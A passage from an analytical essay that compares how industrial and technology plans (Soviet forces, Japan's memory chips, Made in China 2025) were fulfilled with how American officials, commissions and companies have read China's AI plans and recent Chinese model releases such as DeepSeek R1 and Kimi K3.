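The third row shows that some Soviet figures were true. In January 1960 Khrushchev said that he had 3,624,000 men under arms and would cut them by a third. According to Garthoff, Dulles ordered a fresh look, and the military services could not defend their higher figures when pressed for evidence. The agencies concluded that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct". It had deserved some trust from the start because it was below the American figure, even though a leader who wants credit for a large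 cut gains by exaggerating the size of the army beforehand.

The Soviet Union did plan to make the cut, but Khrushchev suspended it in the summer of 1961, during the Berlin crisis. In December 1960 American analysts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out most of it, unless international relations seriously deteriorated.

### Japan's memory chips

Japan's Very Large Scale Integration project, which ran from 1976 to 1980, is the best-known case of a government technology plan that came true. MITI brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to learn how to make the next generations of memory chips. The project cost a little over 70 billion yen, of which the government provided about 30 billion, mostly as loans that the companies had to repay only if they made a profit. Part of the motive was alarm over a rival's plan, IBM's "Future System", a computer design that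 would have needed much denser chips. IBM had abandoned it in 1975, the year before the project began.

About 100 researchers from the five companies worked in a joint laboratory on shared problems, such as the quality of silicon crystals and machines for drawing very fine lines. The companies spent most of the money in their own laboratories, on work closer to products. By about 1982 Japanese firms sold roughly 70 per cent of the world's 64-kilobit memory chips, the leading type at the time. Intel, which had built its business on memory chips, stopped making the main type in 1985.

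How much of this came from the project is uncertain. Japanese firms had already won about 40 per cent of the market for the previous generation of chips by the end of 1979, before the project finished. American firms had cut investment in the recession of 1974 and 1975 and could not meet demand when it recovered. Japanese chips were also more reliable, as the American computer company Hewlett-Packard reported in 1980 after testing both. And 30 billion yen over four years was modest beside what the companies spent on factories, which by the early 1980s was several times that amount every year.

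The project probably saved the companies some duplicated work and gave the weaker ones access to knowledge they lacked. It also helped the camera makers Nikon and Canon start building the machines that print circuits on silicon, which may have been its most lasting effect. The companies would probably have gained a large share of the market without it, though more slowly. An American who took the project seriously in 1976 would have correctly expected their success but overestimated the project's part in it.

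### Made in China 2025

In May 2015 China's State Council published Made in China 2025, which named ten sectors in which Chinese manufacturing should catch up with or overtake the world's best. A technical roadmap known as the Green Book followed, with more than 250 specific targets. The plan alarmed foreign companies and governments. According to The Wire China, the US trade representative mentioned it 116 times in a 2018 report on Chinese trade practices. The roadmap is a better test of how often plans are fulfilled than any single famous project, because it set so many dated targets, including dull ones.

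Two evaluations cover the sectors one by one. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), written for a US congressional commission on China, compares results with the roadmap's targets for global market share, for the share of products and parts made at home, and for particular technologies. Wang, You and colleagues (2026) led a Chinese Academy of Engineering project that drew on 26 academicians and more than 500 industry experts. Their *Evaluation of Breakthrough Development Effectiveness in Ten Key Areas* divides the ten sectors into 16 industries and grades each on market position, technology and independence from foreign suppliers.

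| Industry | Blaugher and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | An example of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric vehicles | Most key targets met | Exceeded | Sales rose from 0.33 million in 2015 to 12.9 million in 2024 |
| Ships and offshore equipment | Most key targets met | Exceeded | Share of new world orders rose from 30% to 74% |
| Electrical equipment | Most key targets met | Exceeded | Largest output in the world |
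| Space equipment | Most key targets met | Met | Own space station and navigation satellites |
| Medicines and medical devices | Most key targets met | Basically met | Chinese share of high-end devices at home rose from under 10% to 40% |
| Rail equipment | Fell short, on exports | Exceeded | A world leader all the same |
| Robots | Fell short | Basically met | Chinese brands have nearly 60% of the home market |
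| Chips | Fell short | Basically met | 16.6% made at home in 2020, against a goal of 50% |
| Aircraft | Fell short | Basically met | A working airliner, without a complete Chinese supply chain |
| Machine tools, farm machinery, new materials | Fell short | Basically met | Under 5% of the world market in farm machinery |
| Operating systems and industrial software | Not graded | Missed | Foreign firms still dominate advanced design software |

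Blaugher and colleagues concluded that China broadly met its goals in about half of the sectors, while Wang and colleagues concluded that the plan's tasks were basically complete, with only one industry in 16 missing its goals. Most of the difference comes from eight industries that Wang and colleagues counted as "basically" meeting their goals, though they still trail the world's best. Without those eight, seven of the 16 industries met their goals, or 44 per cent. Blaugher and colleagues judged five of twelve industries successful, or 42 per cent. Under a strict standard, both assessments therefore give a success rate of about two in five, even though one is from an American commission and the other from a Chinese academy, which had opposite reasons to shade the answer.

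The academy was partly assessing its own work, because its strategy centre had helped produce the roadmap. Its team also gave weight to whether an industry ranked first or among the top four in the world, which is different from meeting the roadmap's target, and this may be why chips passed.

Counts of individual targets give higher figures. In April 2024 the South China Morning Post put the share of targets met at more than 86 per cent, with new materials the lowest sector at 75. A researcher at a Beijing business school, quoted in CKGSB's *Made in China 2025*, estimated 60 to 70 per cent. These counts give a target to build one prototype the same weight as a target to supply half the home market, so they are a better guide to effort than to competitive position.

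The European Chamber of Commerce in China was stricter in its April 2025 report, which found Chinese dominance in three areas: ships, rail, and electric and fuel-saving vehicles, according to the University of Jena's *Made in China 2025*. NBC Connecticut reported the chamber's view that China had missed several key targets but had still become a direct competitor to European and American manufacturers in many fields. Rhodium Group's *Assessing Made in China 2025* (2025), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, treats dependence on imports separately from dependence on foreign firms. When a foreign company moves its factory to China, China imports less but still depends on that company.

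### Why cars succeeded and chips did not

China now accounts for nearly 65 per cent of the world's electric vehicle sales, according to Wang and colleagues, and its battery makers lead the world in both technology and volume. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Made in China 2025* (2026) also lists batteries among the sectors China leads. Blaugher and colleagues attribute this success to long and consistent state support, companies that made their own parts, and very large scale. China had the whole supply chain at home, and no foreign firm held a decisive lead in electric cars in 2015.

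China's chip industry was well funded. Blaugher and colleagues put state-led investment in it at more than $150 billion by 2024, about three times what the United States set aside for chip production under its 2022 CHIPS Act. Yet Chinese makers of chip-making equipment also fell far short of their goal, supplying 16 per cent of their home market in late 2024 against a target of 50 per cent by 2020. In 2023 they met less than 10 per cent of domestic demand for the tools needed to make more advanced chips. The most advanced machines came from a few foreign firms with decades of specialised knowledge. US restrictions on sales of advanced equipment to China probably delayed the advanced work further, but they began in October 2022 and so cannot explain the missed goals for 2020.

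The chip goals came from the roadmap's projection of how the industry might grow, which later readers, including Blaugher and colleagues, treated as a set of targets. Two chip analysts they cite thought the projection rested on "highly questionable assumptions". China did much better in the simpler chips used in cars and appliances, where its share of world manufacturing capacity rose from 19 per cent in 2015 to 33 per cent in 2023. This was one of the larger shifts in the industry, and the missed goals do not reflect it.

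China built the C919, a single-aisle airliner meant to compete with Airbus and Boeing, but it flies with foreign engines. Wang and colleagues report progress on a Chinese engine but concede that the industry lacks a complete supply chain of its own.

The plan was not always the reason China met its targets. Blaugher and colleagues note that state support before 2015 had already put China on course to dominate ships and electrical equipment. The targets for those industries largely followed existing trends, so they were easier to hit and are weaker evidence that planning works.

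### How much of the announced money arrived

Guidance funds are investment funds that Chinese ministries, provinces and cities start with some public money, hoping that state firms, banks and private investors will add the rest. Foreign reports often quote their target sizes as if they were spending. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the two. By early 2020 officials had set up 1,741 funds with a combined target of 11 trillion yuan, or about $1.55 trillion. The funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan, about $672 billion:

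4.76 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.43

An analyst who treated the funds' target as their budget would have overstated the money raised by a factor of about 2.3. Some of the funds were new and still raising money, so the final share of the target raised may have been higher. But a fund can hold cash for years without finding projects to invest in. Even so, $672 billion is an enormous sum, and dismissing the funds because they missed their targets would have been a worse mistake than believing the targets.

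### What the fulfilled plans had in common

| Plan | Committed money | A known technology to catch up with | Critical foreign inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s (unannounced) | Yes | Yes | Few | Carried out |
| Japan's memory chips | Yes | Yes | Some, freely on sale | Carried out |
| China's electric vehicles | Yes | Mostly | Few | Exceeded |
| China's advanced chips | Yes | Yes | Many, later restricted | Missed |
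| China's airliners | Yes | Yes | Engines and other systems | Behind plan |
| Japan's Fifth Generation | Yes | Only for the hardware | Few | Hardware built, larger hopes missed |
| The Soviet economic network | No | No | Few | Never built |

Committed money looks necessary but not sufficient. The one plan without it came to nothing, and only three of the six funded plans succeeded outright. Catching up with an existing technology is much easier than inventing a new one, because the planner knows that it can work and roughly what it costs. Japanese engineers had that advantage with memory chips in 1976, but not with the Fifth Generation's reasoning computers.

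In the table, China's cars and advanced chips differ most clearly in how much they depend on foreign inputs. A supplier, or its government, may be able to stop a plan by cutting off those inputs. But a country that loses access has a strong reason to develop its own supply, so its dependence can fall, and a plan that seems to have failed for this reason may only be late.

Measurable milestones are a weaker guide to success. China's 50 per cent goal for chips was measurable, but China missed it by a wide margin. DARPA's robot truck had dated milestones that made the research worse. Milestones are most useful to outsiders, who can check after three years whether a ten-year plan is on course. Readers of the Soviet Party Programme could have made this check by 1964, when growth had fallen well below what its target dates required.

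These features come from seven cases chosen with the results already known, so they are suggestions to test on new plans and not a formula. The cases are also unusually famous. People remember spectacular successes and embarrassing failures, and forget the plans that half worked. Suppose, for illustration, that of 100 plans 10 triumph, 30 fail and 60 are partly fulfilled, and that people remember 8 of the triumphs, 12 of the failures and 3 of the rest. The share of triumphs among the plans they remember is:

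8 ÷ (8 + 12 + 3) ≈ 0.35

The true share is 0.10, while partial fulfilment, the most common result, makes up only 13 per cent of what they remember. Different people also remember different cases. In 1983, Americans who feared Japan thought of its cars and memory chips, and few had heard of its failed software projects. People can cite China's chip goals or the electric car maker BYD, depending on whether they are inclined to scoff at its plans or fear them.

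The remedy is to choose the targets before looking at the results, as the Green Book's list of 250 allows. Even that list has a bias, because foreigners studied Made in China 2025 so closely only after it had frightened them. China has issued hundreds of other industrial plans, many from provinces and cities, and most have had no comparable evaluation.

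## How China's AI plans have been read in the United States

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* on 20 July 2017, and four specialists in Chinese technology policy published an English translation twelve days later. The plan sets goals for three dates, with the main goal set for 2030, so Americans have argued about it for nine years without being able to check the result.

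| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep in step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Reach a world-leading level in theory, technology and applications, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

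The targets for the core industry imply growth of about 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 per cent a year after that, which is fast but not unusual for a young industry. The planners conceded that China still trailed the developed countries, lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and was weak in high-end chips.

A party and government group for science reform was to coordinate the work, and the Ministry of Science and Technology was to run it through a new office. Companies were to choose the technical approach. The chapter on resources includes no sum of money, and officials were to use existing funds and attract private capital. In the terms used earlier, the 2030 goal was a target without a budget. Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From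 Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*.

The 2030 goal became the best-known part of the document in Washington. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment, according to Transformer's spring 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

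### AI Plus and the five-year plan

China's next national AI plan, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, promotes the use of AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, people's welfare, government and international cooperation. Smart devices and AI agents are to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, though the planners did not explain how to measure this. By 2035 China is to have fully entered a stage of "intelligent" economy and society. The National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning body, coordinates the work, and local governments adapt it to their own conditions. Much of the text concerns farm machinery, diagnosis, elder care and government paperwork. It does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning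 AI that matches or surpasses people at every intellectual task.

AGI does appear briefly in the national plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature adopted in March 2026. In EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to encourage work on AI agents and robots "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The plan also promises more computing power and feasibility studies for very large computing clusters, and gives the AI Plus programme its own box.

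Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first important national policy document to mention AGI. Several specialists in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) read the mention more cautiously. Johanna Costigan noted that that year's government work report, issued at the same session, did not mention AGI. The Chinese term also translates more literally as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a wide range of uses more than humanlike intelligence.

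Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, against six in its predecessor of 2021. That is good evidence that AI has become a priority, but little evidence of how well Chinese models perform. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, drew a stronger lesson in *China's Next Technology Push*. It urged American and European decision-makers to treat the plan's signals as "warnings and calls to action", although it also observed that the plan focused on spreading practical uses of AI.

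### The $70 billion estimate

On 26 July 2018, US Air Force general VeraLinn Jamieson told an audience that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not publish a method, and did not say that the money was public or for research. A year later, two writers in *The Hill* compared the $70 billion, a forecast for the whole of China, with the roughly $4 billion that a single American department, the Pentagon, planned to spend on AI research.

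In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a paper for Georgetown University's CSET, Acharya and Arnold (2019) tried to work out how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research and development. They began with the Finance Ministry's accounts for 2018 and estimated what share of each category went to AI.

For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation for terms such as "machine learning" and found that AI accounted for about 3 per cent of the money. Using the foundation's own categories, the share was between 1 and 3 per cent. For applied research and development, they read the government's calls for proposals, which described 594 sub-projects. Only 22 clearly involved AI, or 85 if they included anything about robots or "smart" systems. Their estimate for military research was mostly guesswork. The ministry had left 309 billion yuan of science spending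 unexplained, so they took all of it as an upper limit for military science, assumed that 60 per cent was research, and applied similar AI shares.

| Type of research | Total in 2018 | Share for AI | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Military | At most $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
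| Total | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

Acharya and Arnold rated the certainty of the total as "very low" and asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from it. That is enough to rule out $70 billion of public research. The government's entire reported research budget in 2018, for medicine, farming, energy and everything else, was $63.3 billion. Even with the upper limit for military research added, AI would have needed more than three quarters of the money:

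70 ÷ (63.3 + 27) ≈ 0.78

American federal agencies planned to spend about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, so the two governments were spending on a similar scale.

The guidance funds described earlier were another source of inflated figures. Acharya and Arnold found 48 funds that might invest in AI, with combined targets of $628 billion. At the rate Chinese funds were raising money, these would have had at most $209 billion. If they had invested it as fast as the quickest large fund, they would have spent about $40 billion in 2018. Perhaps $2 billion to $8 billion of that would have gone to AI businesses, mostly for things other than research.

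Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020), objected that the grants and calls CSET had examined covered only about a tenth of the $60 billion that China's government spent on non-defence research. They doubted that anyone could analyse the rest as closely. This is a fair criticism of the range, but it does little to support the higher figures. For civilian spending on AI to reach even $20 billion, more than a third of the unexamined money would have had to go to AI, compared with at most a tenth of the money CSET examined.

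Conservative Daily News (2020) introduced a new error when it reported this exchange. It quoted the institute's figure of $60 billion for all non-defence research, but in its own words described it as spending on "non-defense AI research", which would be about ten times CSET's highest civilian estimate.

A later CSET study of more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts, however, found that China's armed forces might be spending at least as much on AI as America's, the South China Morning Post reported. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a government can buy a lot of military AI without spending tens of billions on research.

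### The social credit score

In June 2014 the State Council published an outline for building a "social credit system" by 2020. It covered honesty in government, business, society and the courts, and its concerns included food safety, unpaid debts, tax fraud and fake goods. The main method was for agencies to share records, reward those who kept their word and punish those who did not. Many people outside China came to believe that the government was giving every citizen a single score that rose and fell with their behaviour, which the outline did not propose.

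The belief had several real sources. The outline called for rating people's conduct online. In 2015 Ant Financial, an affiliate of Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit, a private score between 350 and 950 that could earn customers perks such as rentals without a deposit. Some cities ran their own pilots. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started its residents at 1,000 points. Chinese courts kept a national blacklist of people who had ignored judgments against them, and barred them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. Foreign accounts often described the company's score, the city pilots and the courts' blacklist as one national system, much as journalists had merged Japan's Fifth Generation project with its supercomputer project.

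In October 2018 Vice President Mike Pence said that by 2020 China's rulers aimed to have a "Social Credit Score" as part of a system for "controlling virtually every facet of human life". Pence described the score as a goal, but other accounts described it as already in operation.

By 2020, China had no national score for individuals. That December the central government told officials to stop broadening what counted as credit and to punish people only where laws or regulations allowed it. The 2017 AI plan had mentioned social credit once, in a sentence about combining AI with blockchain, a type of shared digital record. In the 2026 five-year plan, social credit appears in a chapter on the national market, alongside property rights and bankruptcy.

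China's government still did harm, even though the social credit score that critics described was imaginary. Its blacklists blocked millions of ticket purchases, and police in Xinjiang ran a severe, well-documented surveillance system that did not depend on social credit. Critics who concentrated on the score gave less attention to this surveillance.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its annual report. The report followed six hearings with 59 witnesses, according to USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024). The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission also wanted long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the highest priority for their supplies.

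The recommendation called for the United States to race for AGI, which implied that China was racing too. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". On the same day the journalist Garrison Lovely published *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* in Obsolete. Lovely searched the 793-page report and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race for it.

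The report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024) described Chinese programmes "to dominate technologies of the future", including AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and batteries. According to The Decoder's summary, the commission also cited China's military interest in AI and its lead in the number of research articles. It judged the two countries "neck and neck" overall, with the leader varying by technology. This evidence supports the claim that China wants to lead in AI. But a race to AGI would require much larger investments in a few enormous models, and the commission did not show that Beijing was making them.

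Lovely also found technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called the company OpenAI "a closed model". It defined AGI both as equal to people and as better than the sharpest human minds, which gave its central project two different goals. These errors suggest that few people who knew the subject had checked the text, though they do not prove that the commission was wrong about Beijing.

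One of Lovely's own arguments is weaker. Lovely put China's 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan for its core AI industry at about $190 billion in current dollars, compared it with a market forecast of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States, and took the figures to suggest ordinary industrial growth. At the exchange rate of late 2024, the target was closer to $140 billion, which helps the argument because it is below the forecast for China. But industrial output and market size are different measures, and a state could want the best AI without expecting its own AI industry to be the largest.

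The commission had better evidence available than it used. In April 2023 China's Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI, and a month later the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. The Politburo's call did not amount to a crash programme, but it was at least about general AI.

The commission has since focused more on what the Chinese plans emphasise. *Two Loops* (2026), a USCC working paper, argues that China is building an advantage through open models and the data that its factories produce when they use AI. Controls on the chips used to train the largest models might not prevent this. The AI Plus plan had already set out that strategy.

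### The strongest case that China seeks supremacy

Those who believe that China wants to dominate AI can cite the government's own words. Its 2017 plan sought a "first-mover advantage" and called for AI to strengthen command, weapons and defence generally. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the government has promised "extraordinary measures" for AI and other advanced fields, and researchers noticed a new confidence in its latest plan. Janes, the defence publisher, noted that the plan gives priority to what the Chinese armed forces call "intelligentised" warfare.

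China has put money behind some of its stated plans. Charles Sun, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, described a proposed 20 per cent price preference for domestic products in government purchasing, and subsidies that reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres using Chinese chips. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, though most of those firms do not make AI models. This is stronger evidence of intent than a speech. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have declared an interest in AGI. If one of these companies built it, Beijing could take control of it whatever its plans had said.

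The absence of AGI from AI Plus cannot prove that nobody in the government is working on it, because a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. As with the Soviet missiles, it is more useful to look for the traces a large hidden effort would leave. One likely trace, according to Transformer, is a concentration of advanced chips. A state programme for AGI would need to gather them in a few places, and the Chinese government has made no concerted move to do so. This is good evidence against a crash programme, although it would be stronger if outsiders could count the chips.

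Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave Congress a reading opposite to Helberg's. At an April 2026 House hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", Chan (2026) testified that the goal of Chinese policymakers was "not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful tool. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese developers compete in other ways, partly because they lack chips and partly because of what Beijing wants. Transformer summarises these other ways of competing as efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German institute MERICS, cautions that even this strategy may not work.

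In the best-known reply to Lovely, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, agreed that China was not racing and wrote that "there is no Chinese Manhattan Project." Gwern relied on the physicist Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's and had recently met officials, investors and researchers in China. Hsu reported that they had no interest in an AI arms race and expected to copy whatever the Americans achieved and then make more money from it.

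Hsu's report deserves some weight because it went against his usual view, but it rested on one visitor's conversations in 2024. Two months after Gwern wrote, DeepSeek's R1 model showed that at least one Chinese company was close behind the Americans, and the five-year plan has since mentioned general AI. Hsu's account also describes a kind of ambition, since a country that plans to let its rival pay for the discoveries and then outsell it intends to come out ahead.

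Gwern's main question was what the United States would do if it won. If it reached AGI a year before China, Beijing would learn that AGI was possible, have strong reason to start a crash programme of its own, and be able to imitate or steal much of the method. The lead would soon disappear unless the American government was willing to use that year to stop the Chinese programme by sabotage or force. Supporters of a race can answer that an AGI might improve itself quickly enough to make a one-year lead permanent. The case for racing would then depend on how fast AI can improve itself, and China's published plans contain no information about that.

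### What the companies asked for

The industry has warned about Chinese AI since at least 2017, the year the State Council issued its plan. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Transformer traces the argument over the next nine years and finds that it was used to support very different requests.

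| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, 2018 | Restrictions on technology such as face recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead | Lighter regulation |
| Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | More military spending on AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, 2024 | A Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
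| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first | Tighter limits on selling chips to China |
| Nvidia, which makes the chips | America wins by sharing its technology with the world | Looser limits on selling chips to China |
| OpenAI, 2025 | American AI must prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" | Data centres, government contracts and looser copyright rules |

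Amodei and Nvidia both invoked competition with China but drew opposite conclusions about chip exports, so the fact of competition cannot by itself settle which policy is better. Facts that would help, such as how quickly Chinese firms could replace American chips with their own, rarely appeared in the advertisements. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the political appeal of invoking China: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

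Several of these people stood to gain directly. Wang's company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar construction programme to beat China. He then started a hedge fund, now worth more than $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The investment is one sign that he may well believe his argument, but it also gives him a reason to keep other people believing it.

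The request did not always decide the outcome. California's governor vetoed the safety bill in September 2024, but his main stated reason was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the war in Ukraine and the arrival of ChatGPT would have raised it anyway.

Transformer discloses an interest of its own. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for work at CSET and RAND, and people from that circle helped design the controls on chip sales that the Biden administration imposed in October 2022. CSET produced the careful recount of Chinese spending, and it had also employed officials who thought the competition serious enough to cut off China's chips. These positions are consistent, because someone can believe that China's government spends a few billion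 dollars a year on AI research and still want to keep China from catching up.

### How Chinese readers saw American plans

The 2017 plan was partly a response to other countries' plans. In the plan's opening pages, the State Council wrote that the major developed countries were issuing AI strategies and trying to "seize the initiative", so China must act too. The Obama administration had published a national plan for AI research in October 2016. In 2016 and 2017, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, had beaten two of the world's best players of Go, a game with a long history in China. American officials later took China's strategies as a reason to hurry, as Chinese planners had done with foreign ones.

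Chinese military writers also tended to credit their rival with more military AI than public reporting supported, according to CSET's review of 58 journal articles written between 2016 and 2020 by officers, defence engineers and academics in China. Some relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American investment, as Americans had with the $70 billion figure, and CSET compared the resulting overestimate to the missile gap. The Chinese writers worried especially about a new American anti-ship missile that uses AI to find its targets, and about software that might attack Chinese command systems. They often cited the American lead as a reason to speed up Chinese research. They also described serious difficulties at home, including too little data, too few advanced chips and soldiers without technical training.

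The study cannot show what China's leaders believed, because it relies on journal articles, whose writers have careers and budgets to protect. A Chinese engineer who wants money for AI has a reason to exaggerate American progress, just as a Pentagon contractor has a reason to exaggerate China's.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where one Chinese participant said that the plan made it very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. Chorzempa found similar language in the two countries' plans. The American government wants "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, and Chinese planners write about winning the "strategic initiative" and storming "heavily fortified positions". Both governments want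 AI to spread quickly and both favour open models. They differ most over the role of the state, which the American plan treats mainly as an obstacle to be removed.

Official Chinese writing about AI is often less dramatic. In *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, the National Development and Reform Commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This differs from a comparison to the atomic bomb because many countries used those technologies without any one country monopolizing them.

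American policy has also changed the Chinese plans. Paul Triolo, one of the translators of the 2017 text, wrote in the DigiChina forum that the 2026 plan is much more explicit than the previous one about breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies, and that the earlier plan predated Washington's chip controls. China had wanted to make its own chips since at least the Made in China 2025 plan, but the controls made that aim more urgent. An American who now cites the 2026 plan as evidence of Chinese hostility is therefore partly citing a reaction to American decisions.

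### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Three days later, the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

Contacts became politically awkward after that. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, and conservatives accused him of mixing with Chinese officials. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. According to Transformer, the *Wall Street Journal* reported within about a week that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, led by Bessent.

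President Trump has said that "we are leading China by a lot", a remark Brookings used to open a podcast on whether the AI race exists. His claim is in tension with the warnings that have justified much of American AI policy, though a leader can still fear losing its lead. In September 2026 Chan and two colleagues addressed that fear in "Can we slow down AI without losing to China?", and Brookings scheduled a public discussion for 6 October on how the United States and China would regulate AI models for safety.

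## Testing claims of an AI lead against measurements

How far the United States is ahead in AI partly determines whether it can slow down without losing its lead. Outsiders can measure the lead far better than anyone could count Soviet missiles in 1960, because they can give American and Chinese models the same problems and compare the answers. But the two biggest alarms about Chinese AI each followed the release of a single model, and people drew conclusions within days.

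### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within days Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, celebrated an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front.

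Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compared how officials and ordinary enthusiasts in both countries discussed R1 in the following months. DeepSeek had trained it on Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened so that it could sell them in China under American export controls. Each group saw something different in them:

| Who | What the chips behind R1 meant to them |
|---|---|
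| American officials | A choke point that leaks |
| Reddit users | Nvidia's share price |
| Xinhua | A blockade that failed |
| Users of Zhihu, a Chinese discussion site | China's continuing dependence on Nvidia's software |

American officials took R1's success as a reason for tighter controls, and Xinhua took it as proof that controls only push Chinese firms to innovate. Both governments found support for what they already believed. Liu and Widder describe a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, whose results are then taken as evidence of the race. They conclude that "who is winning?" is the wrong question, but their study mainly shows that officials had little interest in answering it carefully. It is possible to measure which country's models solve more problems, though the answer settles less than politicians hope.

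Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The next day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened with "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, the building of the parts of a website that users see. The same article mentioned that American companies had newer systems on the way. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

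As with Sputnik, observers took K3's real success in one field, front-end coding, for a general lead. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 scored 1,679 on a front-end coding test, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 solved about 39 per cent, while some American models solved close to 90. British and American government testers also had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5.

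The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, presented this as a sign that "China's AI lead is fluid", but K3 was not in the lead in July either.

### Measuring a lag in months

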